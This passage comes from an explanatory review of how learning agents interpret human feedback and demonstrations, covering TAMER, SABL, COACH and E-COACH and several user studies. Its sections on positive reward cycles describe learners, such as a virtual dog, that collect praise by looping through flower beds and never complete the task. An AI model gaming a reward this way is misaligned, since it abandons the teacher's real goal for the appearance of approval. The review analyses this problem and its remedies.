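Kompatscher and colleagues report that, in a separate evaluation with experts, the group method produced 87% more preferences than comparing pairs. This figure overstates the gain in information because the program turns one judgement about two groups into several pairs, which may include recordings the user never compared directly.

When the program picks the state, the learner learns nothing from the choice itself. On the six-tile map, suppose the learner sees a route from the bottom right corner along the bottom row. If the program picked that corner, the learner can conclude only that grey costs at least as much as white, which leaves 50% of the combinations. If an ideal teacher picked it, the learner can also conclude that grey costs less than three times as much as white, because otherwise she would have started at the top right. That leaves 33%.

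Brown and Niekum built a learner that reasons in this way, favouring rewards under which the demonstrations look both correct and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than a standard learner. But the demonstrations came from their own set-cover program, so the teacher matched the learner's assumptions. A person might start at the bottom right only because she didn't think of the other corner. If grey costs five times as much as white, the same reasoning would then make the learner rule out the true reward. In the planet study, 35 of the 40 unguided teachers made a suboptimal choice.

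## What people mean when they approve or disapprove of an action

A teacher who recommends a move says which move she wants, but when she gives a thumbs up, as the people who rated the robot in virtual reality did, the learner has to work out what she approved of and by what standard.

Suppose a dog takes one step along a path and its owner says "good dog". The dog could treat the praise as something pleasant to get more of, a sign of what the owner will praise next time, evidence that the step was correct, or a sign that the dog did better than usual. Researchers have built learning programs on each of these interpretations.

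| What "good" stands for | What the learner does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Acts to collect as much praise as possible over time | Standard reinforcement learning |
| The teacher's opinion of the action | Predicts her approval and takes the action with the highest prediction | TAMER |
| Evidence about the correct action | Works out which policy she is probably teaching | Policy Shaping, SABL |
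| An advantage | Makes the action more likely, in proportion to the feedback | Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) |

### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest design uses the teacher's comments as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning program. This can go wrong even when every comment is right.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied the problem in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach the house in the top right by following the path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flower beds.

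Suppose the owner gives 1 for every correct step, including a step out of the flower beds, and −1 for every wrong one. The dog can then go up twice, right once, down through two flower-bed tiles, and left to where it started. The loop earns four rewards and two punishments, a gain of 2, and the dog can repeat it. This is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with more reward than punishment.

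With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight home is worth 3.44 and circling forever is worth 4.09, so a dog that maximises praise never goes in. With a discount factor of 0.5, going home is worth 1.88 and circling is worth 1.62, so the dog goes home, because it cares too little about later praise to accept the punishments.

The owner could break the cycle by rewarding only the dog's arrival at the house, or by punishing steps in the wrong direction more heavily. Potential shaping, which subtracts on the next step what it added for reaching a state, also prevents cycles from yielding a net gain. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee for potential shaping assumes that the number attached to each state stays fixed. But a person's feedback may change as she teaches.

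### How people rewarded virtual dogs

People who meant their praise as a reward to collect would avoid such cycles, or remove them once a learner began to exploit them, while people who meant it as a comment on the action would have no reason to worry about them. Ho and colleagues used this difference to find out which kind of learner people have in mind.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback to 24 different dogs, each of which took a single step. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, coded as −1, to a few treats, coded as 1. On average, the route through the flower beds earned a dog 1.20. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers counted a cycle through the flower beds only if the participant had said that a dog would prefer such a mixture of punishments and rewards to nothing.

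People used the slider in different ways. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house, so a dog could earn their praise by walking back and forth. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they probably understood it.

The wording of the scale made little difference. Of 80 more people, half could give only physical feedback, such as a shock or a biscuit, and half could only scold or praise. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

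In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog improved according to a fixed script, whatever they did. On the last day it walked the cycle through the flower beds and still earned 0.67 on average. Ho, Littman and colleagues had already reported these data, and those from the 39 people, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), which adds that 24 of the 37 gave a positive total. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other.

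In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the cycle. The average total was then 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before.

In the third set of experiments, the learners could respond to the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people taught one of six programs for ten days. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a signal of whether an action was correct. People taught all six to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as a signal. The reward-maximising programs tended to collect praise on the path without entering the house.

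The teachers did not adapt to the reward-maximising learners, giving them about as much reward for the intermediate steps as they gave the others, and in some comparisons slightly more. They did the same when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog, and when it never made random moves that might have hidden what it was doing. They had less success with learners that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error, because planners are better at finding a cycle.

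The task itself could be taught by reward. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished steps into the flower beds or back along the path, taught it to all six programs.

The experiments give strong evidence that people don't design their praise for a learner that maximises it, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. The people who rewarded every step onto the path were not marking correct actions, and a teacher who only marked correct actions would have no reason to reduce her praise over time. Ho and colleagues also note that rewarding the learner and marking correct actions can overlap, because praise would be a strange way to mark an action as correct if it were not pleasant to receive.

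*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for learners to treat praise as information. In one example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have had no reason to continue.

### Praise as something to predict

TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2008, avoids positive reward cycles by ignoring future praise. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The learner predicts how much the teacher would approve of each available action, and takes the one with the highest prediction. If it keeps a separate prediction H(s, a) for every action in every state, it updates the prediction after feedback *f* like this:

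new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + η · ( f − old H(s, a) )

The original version bases its predictions on features of the states, so a comment also affects its predictions for similar situations. It makes no update when the teacher gives no feedback.

In the garden example, a TAMER learner steps back along the path only if it predicts more approval for that step than for going forward. It walks home if the teacher's feedback shows which steps are correct, but if the teacher praises every step onto the path equally, it predicts the same approval in either direction.

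The method relies entirely on the teacher to consider later rewards. In the earlier row of tiles A, B, C and D, A is worth 1 and D is worth 6. A teacher who rates each step by its immediate reward gives 1 for stepping left from B onto A and nothing for stepping right onto C. The learner then goes left and never reaches D. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that TAMER did poorly with this kind of feedback in a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid.

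A prediction can also fall after praise. Suppose the teacher praises an action several times in quick succession, the program adds the praise up to 5, and the learner predicts 5 for that action and 4 for an alternative. The teacher then praises the first action once more, which counts as 1. If η is 0.5, the prediction drops from 5 to 3, and the learner switches to the alternative.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward.

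### Praise as evidence, and what silence means

Other learners, such as Griffith and colleagues' Policy Shaping (2013), use each comment as evidence about which action is correct. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues' Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) adds a model of when teachers stay silent (*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, 2014).

In this model, the teacher first decides whether the action matches the policy she wants to teach, and she gets this wrong with probability ε. Then she decides whether to comment. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was correct, and with probability μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong. The chance of silence is therefore:

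P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) · μ⁺ + ε · μ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = ε · μ⁺ + (1 − ε) · μ⁻

The learner looks for the policy that makes the whole history of praise, punishment and silence most probable. The next table uses an error rate of 5% and three habits that Loftin and colleagues gave their simulated teachers.

| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action |
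|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on both kinds of action | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

The first teacher's silence carries no information. A teacher who mostly praises is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a correct one, so silence works as mild punishment. When a teacher mostly punishes, silence works as mild praise. Spoken praise is stronger evidence than silence in either case, because it is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the teacher's habit.

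A learner that misinterprets silence can fail to identify what the teacher wants. Loftin and colleagues tested SABL on a grid where the teacher might have any of 192 policies in mind. Their simulated teacher usually praised correct actions and stayed silent after mistakes. SABL needed 65 steps on average to identify the policy when it was set to assume this habit, and 153 when it was set to assume that the teacher commented on both correct actions and mistakes. When it was set to assume that the teacher mostly punished mistakes, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after mistakes as approval.

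A second version, I-SABL, infers the habit from the feedback. Once it has learned the correct action in one situation, it can check how the teacher responds to right and wrong actions there and use this to interpret her silence elsewhere. It needed 69 steps with the same teacher, almost as few as the learner that was given her habit at the start.

People differ in when they praise, punish or stay silent. Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase rats that approached a field from twelve positions. Their table classifies 125 participants as mostly praising, 93 as commenting on both correct and incorrect actions, 6 as mostly punishing and 3 as rarely commenting. These add up to 227, but the two studies had only 169 people. The table probably counts training sessions, since some people trained more than one dog.

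In the first study, SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as a number to maximise did so in 17% and 19%. One of these ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. Both added up repeated comments on an action, whereas SABL used only the last one, which let teachers correct mistakes. This difference may account for part of the gap. In the second study, which compared SABL with I-SABL more directly and used amateur dog trainers as teachers, I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

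### One step, three reputations

TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume that a teacher's judgment of an action does not depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing the green ones.

The researchers told each participant that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 for an electric shock to 50 for treats, with 0 for doing nothing.

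Each dog made three walks. On the first two, it behaved in the bad, alright or good way, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the three groups' ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was identical in all groups.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
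| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Ratings in the bad group differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour.

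This result is weaker evidence that people reward a mediocre action when it is an improvement. The mean of 9.8 is significantly above zero at the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test (Z = 1.71), but would not be in a two-sided test. The preprint does not give the group sizes, but the means, standard deviations and test results suggest roughly 15 to 20 people in each group.

### Feedback as an advantage

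MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a learner has three actions, whose values are 2, 6 and 10 regardless of which one it usually takes.

| What the learner usually does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
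| Always takes the worst action | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Always takes the middle action | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the best action | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

Teachers praise the middle action if the learner has been doing badly and criticize it if the learner has been doing well. They give more praise for larger improvements. Their praise for the best action fades as the learner improves, which would explain why people give a dog smaller rewards as it gets better, although MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may also just get tired.

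The ratings of the dog only partly fit this account. The advantage is positive for the group with the bad dog and negative for the group with the good dog, which matches their ratings. But when a dog that has always taken the detour takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is zero, whereas the mean rating was −18.3. These participants may have been annoyed that the dog kept ignoring their feedback, or may have judged the step partly by the route they wanted.

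Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans uses feedback of this kind to change the policy directly. Ordinary actor-critic programs have one part that chooses actions, the actor, and another that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected, the critic. Here the person replaces the critic. After each action, the learner changes the numbers θ that determine its policy π:

new θ = old θ + η · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

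The gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing the gradient by the action's probability compensates for the teacher seeing rare actions less often.

Suppose the learner takes the worst of the three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Its average is 2.6, so the middle action has an advantage of 3.4. If the policy follows the Boltzmann rule with one adjustable number per action, and η is 0.1, a single comment of 3.4 raises the chance of the middle action from 5% to 8.8%. The chance of the best action also rises to 6.3%, because the worst action has become less likely.

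The learner converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback meets this condition on average:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here Q is the value under the learner's current policy, and v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in the state. The teacher can use the advantage, the action value, or the action value plus 5. v(s) has no effect on average because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so its contributions across the different actions cancel out.

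This is still a lot to ask of teachers, because their feedback has to reflect how much better one action is than another, including the later consequences. A teacher who can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down cannot express that in any single piece of feedback.

### Training a robot in real time

People need about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, but the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The researchers therefore applied each comment to the action from six steps earlier. The robot also kept a fading record of its recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one comment could affect a series of actions.

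The trainer could give −1, +1 or +4. With −1 and +1, the credit for earlier actions halved in a little under half a second, but with +4 it took nearly four minutes, which let the trainer reward a long sequence at once.

The robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two the trainer built up in stages.

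This comparison shows that the method can work on a physical robot with noisy camera images, but not that people's feedback is an advantage. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, and the long eligibility trace gave the method an ability that TAMER lacked.

### When the feedback is of another kind

A designer can't know in advance which standard a teacher will use. Shah and colleagues therefore examined COACH with three kinds of feedback:

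- Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the step.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the policy that the teacher wants and 0 if it doesn't.
- Advantage feedback is the advantage under the learner's current policy.

They criticize COACH for leaving out the discount factor and giving a comment on the tenth step of a walk the same weight as one on the first. In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 immediately. The first path is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6. At 0.5, it is worth 9, but a learner that ignores discounting counts it as 14 and takes the wrong path.

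They propose a variant called episodic COACH, or E-COACH, which starts a new trace *e* at the beginning of each walk and counts the steps *t*:

new e = old e + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

new θ = old θ + η · γᵗ · f · new e

In E-COACH, a comment affects every action since the start of the walk, and later comments count for less. Shah and colleagues show that, with reward feedback, its expected update matches that of a standard reinforcement learning method. They argue that E-COACH also converges with the other two kinds of feedback.

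The paper's abstract overstates the case against the original algorithm. It describes COACH as potentially suboptimal with all three kinds of feedback, but the paper's discussion of advantage feedback concludes that COACH should converge with that kind, as MacGlashan and colleagues argued. The failures occur with reward and policy feedback, which the original convergence condition doesn't generally cover.

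The argument for E-COACH with policy feedback also has a gap, because it assumes that a learner following the teacher's policy earns a 1 at every step forever. In the garden, the feedback stops when the dog enters the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four approvals on the way home are worth 3.44, while stepping up and down between the first two tiles earns a 1 every other step and is worth 5.26. E-COACH maximises the total feedback, so its best policy here is a positive reward cycle. The argument holds if the task never ends, or if the teacher keeps approving after the dog is home. It also assumes that the learner gets close to the best policy, but the result for reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a point where progress stalls.

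In Shah and colleagues' simulation on the ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, which came from a program that applied each definition consistently. People may switch between definitions, and Shah and colleagues note that human teachers do not typically give immediate reward.

### The policy the teacher has in mind

The participants who trained the virtual dog learned how it usually behaved from two walks and a label. In general, a teacher has to infer the learner's policy from what the interface shows, and she judges actions against the policy she believes the learner has.

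Suppose the learner with the three actions has improved and now takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The teacher has been watching old recordings and thinks the learner still always takes the worst one, so she compares every action with a value of 2 instead of the correct average of 9.4.

| Action | Correct advantage | Feedback from the mistaken teacher |
|---|---|---|
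| Worst | −7.4 | 0 |
| Middle | −3.4 | 4 |
| Best | 0.6 | 8 |

COACH can tolerate this mistake because the feedback is too high by the same amount, 7.4, for every action. The convergence condition allows this, and the average push towards the best action is the same as with the correct advantages. But a single comment can mislead the learner, because praise for the middle action makes that action more likely. The errors cancel out only if the teacher comments consistently on all three actions. If she is wrong about what the learner will do in later states, she will misjudge the action values themselves, which the condition doesn't allow.

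SABL would treat the praise for the middle action as strong evidence that it was correct. TAMER would rank the three actions correctly as long as the teacher's belief about the learner stayed the same. But if she rated the middle action 4 when she thought the learner was bad, then rated the best action 0.6 after noticing the learner had improved, TAMER would rank the middle action higher until later feedback corrected the ranking.

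People can keep track of a simple learner quite well. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated on average at 0.95 with its true ability, though the figure for their ratings of its daily improvement was only 0.44. But they saw every step the dog took on a map of nine tiles, and a teacher who sees a few short recordings of a car on a highway has much less information.

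An interface that stores feedback for later training should therefore also store what the teacher had seen when she gave it. Without that record, praise for the middle action could mean either that she thought it was the best available or that she was relieved to see an improvement. The designer can also ask a more precise question, such as "Was that the best move?" or "Was that better than usual?" These can have different answers, and a plain thumbs up leaves each teacher to decide which question she is answering.

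## Whether seeing the learner's reward estimate helps people teach

A teacher who misjudges the learner may praise a mediocre action or correct a mistake the learner has already stopped making. Showing her the learner's reward estimate should prevent this only if it gives her a more accurate idea of the learner and that idea improves her feedback. She could understand the display and still give the same feedback as before. She could also give better feedback without understanding the learner any better, perhaps because the display reminded her of a goal she had overlooked.

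The grid interface can't show whether either of these happened, because everyone taught with its display. A direct test would have the same people teach with the reward map on some grids and without it on others, while the learner treated their clicks the same way. Experiments that use sentences or recordings instead of a coloured map meet some of these conditions.

### Scouts that explain their plans

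Luyao Yuan, who led the grid study, also led *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which used a computer game in which the player commands three robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, and they can detect a tile's contents only from nearby. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. The player sees how important each goal is, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts aren't given these weights and start with an estimate of 25% for each goal.

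In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the player accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their shared estimate and move. They make only one set of proposals per round, so the player can't steer them by rejecting routes until she likes the plan.

The scouts assume she follows the Boltzmann rule when she chooses between team plans that include the route and plans that leave it out. A plan's value is the sum of its scores for the four goals, each multiplied by that goal's weight. Suppose including a route adds 2 to the score for time and subtracts 1 from the score for gold. With α at 1 and equal weights, the scouts expect her to accept with probability 0.56. If she does, and the step size is 0.1, the weight for time rises to 32.7% and the weight for gold falls to 19.5%. The other two weights fall to 23.9% each because all four must total 100%. The scouts then take a further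 step, as the teacher-aware learner does, by comparing her three answers with the seven other combinations of yes and no she could have given.

The scouts propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate, even if another proposal would teach them more. A player who cares about the suspicious devices and sees three routes that avoid them can tell that something is wrong. The proposals therefore show players the same kind of information as the policy arrows on the grid, and the explanations show something closer to what the colours show.

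Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 people to three groups of 45. The scouts planned and learned the same way in every group, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the display.

| Group | What came with each route on the map | Final correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | Did players' understanding of the scouts improve during the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
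| Proposals only | A sentence saying which route the scout proposed | 0.2 | No |
| Brief explanation | The route's main benefit, such as being among the fastest 1% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Full explanation | The benefit, what the scout would give up for it, and how its weights were changing | 0.5 | Yes, and it ended highest |

The correlations compare the scouts' ordering of the goals with the correct one. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and unrelated orders average about 0. The four goals form six pairs. If no two goals are equally important, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, 0.4 means 70%, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so the scouts learned very little from players who saw only proposals.

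The difference between the groups appeared early. The test results imply that group membership accounted for about 22% of the variation in the scouts' accuracy a quarter of the way through the game, and about 15% at the end. This is good evidence that explanations can improve feedback, even when the feedback is only yes or no.

### Better feedback came before better understanding

To measure understanding, Yuan and colleagues regularly asked players to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. The players who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning (p = 0.78). They had watched the scouts' plans throughout, but different weights can produce the same plan, just as different rewards can produce the same arrows on a map.

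The timing of the results fits poorly with Yuan and colleagues' argument that explanations lead to better answers by helping players understand the scouts' estimate. The scouts with explanations were already ahead at the first quarter of the game, when their estimates levelled off, but the groups' understanding of the scouts differed reliably only from the halfway point. Players with brief explanations understood the scouts significantly better than players with none only at the end.

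A simpler account is that the explanations helped people judge the routes. People can't easily tell from a line on a map whether a route is unusually fast. A player whose main goal is speed can accept a route that the scout describes as one of the fastest, even if she doesn't know how the scout weighs the four goals. The experiment can't distinguish this account from Yuan and colleagues' because the same sentences describe both the route and the scout's priorities. The sliders may also have been too crude to detect an early improvement in understanding.

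From the halfway point, players who received full explanations understood the scouts significantly better than players who received brief ones, but their scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have been too busy with the map and the three scouts' messages to use the extra detail when they answered, or that the feedback may have been too coarse for the detail to matter. With eight possible combinations of answers in a round, a player can often find the best one with only a rough idea of what the scouts believe.

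These explanations call for different changes to an interface. If players are overloaded, the designer should show less or give them more time. If the feedback is too coarse, the designer should let players say more, for instance by grading a route or marking the part they dislike. Coarse feedback could be a problem in the grid too, since ten arrows give players barely more options than eight combinations of answers.

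The groups also reported similar trust in the scouts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination in the end, so players had little reason to distrust them.

### Learning a reward by watching

The players who saw only proposals might have understood the scouts better if the scouts had chosen routes that revealed their priorities. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tested a program that selects examples of an agent's behaviour for this purpose and sets questions to find out what the viewer has misunderstood.

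If a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, we learn only a lower limit, as with the detour around the grey tile. Mud is at least twice as bad as a step. A second example can add an upper limit. If the robot later crosses mud because the detour would take four extra steps, mud is at most four times as bad as a step.

Lee and colleagues analysed data from 204 people, split equally into three groups. One group watched selected examples. Another also answered test questions and saw the correct answers. A third received further examples and questions after each mistake until they answered one correctly. The typical number of examples and questions was the same in all groups. Afterwards everyone predicted the agent's path in new situations, and the researchers measured how much less reward each predicted path would earn than the best one.

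The average loss was 0.42 for people who only watched and 0.24 for those who received the extra help, 43% less (p = 0.027). The group that got questions but no extra examples averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks. However, the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own understanding. Asking people whether they understand what the learner wants may therefore miss a real difference that asking them to predict where it will go next can detect.

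People in this study were learning about an agent whose reward never changed, and they gave it no feedback. During teaching, the learner's reward estimate changes after every comment, so a teacher's understanding of it may soon be out of date, even if they have just passed a test. The study also can't show whether people who predict an agent's path more accurately would teach it better.

### Watching the robot or hearing what it is unsure of

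A robot can act out its current policy or name the part of the task it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compared these two approaches using a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The researchers told participants to value keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, staying away from the laptop, and staying away from people. Participants taught the robot by guiding the arm by hand.

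Twelve people each taught under three conditions, in varying order:

- In the unguided condition, the robot asked for a demonstration and gave no other information.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried out the movement that its current reward estimate favoured.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it.

Under each condition, people gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot's earlier training had neglected distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. The researchers added the new demonstrations to the earlier ones, trained a new reward estimate, and used the intended reward to score the movements that the estimate selected. On their scale, the worst and best available movements are 1 apart.

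| Condition | How the learner interpreted the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | All four features counted equally | −0.018 |
| Rollout | All four features counted equally | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Mainly as evidence about the named feature | +0.021 |
| Explanation | All four features counted equally | −0.017 |

Merker and colleagues mainly compare the first three rows, where explanations led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001). This gain can't all be credited to the person, because it disappeared when the learner treated the explained demonstrations like any others (last row). The result was then about as bad as with no guidance.

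The learner's model explains how this can happen. It is the Boltzmann rule with a separate β for each of the four features φ, which stands for how much attention the person gives that feature. The features' weights are θ:

P(movement) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ )

Someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt. A learner that assumes she attends equally to both will infer that tilting is acceptable. A learner that is given the robot's request to focus on the laptop can assume she paid little attention to the mug's angle and avoid this inference. The learner used this information in the explanation condition.

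When Merker and colleagues gave the learner the same kind of weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant, although the explanation condition still did slightly better. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the explanation itself. Without an explanation, however, the learner would have no reason to assume that people had focused on the right feature. An explanation may help partly by letting the learner interpret feedback correctly, even if the feedback is no better.

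After an explanation, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot they often emphasised the wrong one. But on average, their demonstrations after an explanation kept the arm only slightly farther from the named object. In the laptop task, for example, the distance score was 0.380 with an explanation and 0.378 without guidance.

This may be partly because people understood the request differently. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the arm as far away as they could, while others brought it closer to show what distance was still safe. These demonstrations pulled the average in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the robot's intended behaviour. Asking "How close to the laptop may I go?" might also have prevented the confusion, because it specifies the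 kind of answer needed.

The researchers also told people to focus on what the robot didn't understand for the rollout and explanation conditions, but to demonstrate the task as well as they could for the unguided one. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. A robot working alone would have to identify that feature itself. Merker and colleagues propose looking for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep steady the features they attend to. If the robot picked the wrong feature, it would direct the teacher's attention to something it had already learned.

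Five people liked the explanation best, five the rollout, and two no guidance. One who liked the rollout said it let them make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". A teacher who works this way gives policy-dependent feedback, because her demonstration depends on what the robot just did.

### Explanations attached to questions

Guiding a robot arm takes effort, and people may find it hard to control four features at once. Watching two movements and choosing the better one is easier. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested whether an explanation helps with this kind of feedback, using recordings of a simulated arm and the same four aims.

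Another 12 people each taught under four conditions, which combined two starting estimates with two ways of presenting questions. The learner started with either the misleading estimate from earlier demonstrations or a corrected one that treated the neglected feature as uncertain. The questions came either alone or with an explanation that the robot was uncertain about a particular feature and that the person should focus on it. Each condition had two tasks of ten questions. The earlier demonstrations came from a simulated person, so everyone began with the same learner.

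Both the corrected starting estimate and the explanation led to significantly better rewards after ten questions. The effects were also very consistent across people, with effect sizes (partial eta squared, maximum 1) of 0.92 for the starting estimate and 0.87 for the explanation. With the misleading starting estimate, adding an explanation raised the reward by 1.55 times the standard deviation of the gain across people. Correcting the starting estimate without an explanation did about as well, at 1.36, and doing both gave 5.84. These figures measure how reliably people's results improved, so even the largest doesn't mean the robot's behaviour changed dramatically.

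In the method Merker and colleagues set out, the explanation also changes the learner, although they describe the starting estimate and the explanation as the only things that varied. Suppose movement A scores 1 point better than B on distance from the laptop and 2 points worse on keeping the mug upright, and the person gives each feature a weight of 1. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, she chooses A with probability 0.27 if she considers both features, and 0.73 if she considers only distance from the laptop.

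If she chooses A after the robot has asked her to focus on the laptop, an ordinary learner lowers the weight for uprightness by twice as much as it raises the weight for the laptop. The learner in this method does not change the weight for uprightness. It also uses its assumption about her attention to choose the next pair of movements, so people who get an explanation may see different questions. The experiment therefore tests three changes together. Adding a condition in which people read the explanation but the learner ignored it would show how much the explanation improved their answers.

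In the simulations, explanations eventually led to worse rewards than no explanation for a learner with the misleading starting estimate. With real people, explanations helped the same kind of learner. The simulated people could weigh all the features at once, whereas real people may find it hard to weigh four and benefit from concentrating on one. But the results may also differ because the simulations covered other neglected features and a second setting, or because the disadvantage shows up only after more than ten questions.

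It arises because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the weight for the named feature grows, the others shrink. A person who keeps focusing on the laptop could eventually teach the robot to neglect the mug. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested when to do so.

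Participants also rated questions with explanations as easier to answer and clearer in purpose. Their average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 25 to about 17. The explanation given with physical demonstrations had not significantly reduced workload, perhaps because people still had to guide the arm through the same movement. Participants did not feel significantly more able to tell the robot what it needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all.

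### Recognising a harmful update

A teacher may also need to know how her last feedback changed the learner, because a learner can get worse even after correct feedback. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people notice when this happens. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and every step. Participants, who knew the scores, reviewed the agent's path and supplied a better move wherever they disagreed with one.

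The program then proposed a new policy. It did not estimate a reward, but chose from a small set of ready-made policies the one that agreed with most of the corrections. Solomon and colleagues warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They analysed data from 280 people in four groups:

- The control group learned that the agent had changed and had to accept the update.
- The same-board group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
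- The random-board group watched both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- The contrast group watched both on a board where their scores differed most.

In each of five rounds, the three groups other than the control group could accept or reject the update. Comparing these three groups isolates the effect of the choice of recording only in the first round, because people's earlier choices also affected which updates they judged in later rounds.

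Repeating the same board helped people judge what had happened on that board. When an update was an improvement, 90% of decisions in the same-board group were correct for that board, compared with 78% in the contrast group. But the repetition misled people about the agent's general ability. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, the same-board group chose the better policy only 42% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 73% for the contrast group.

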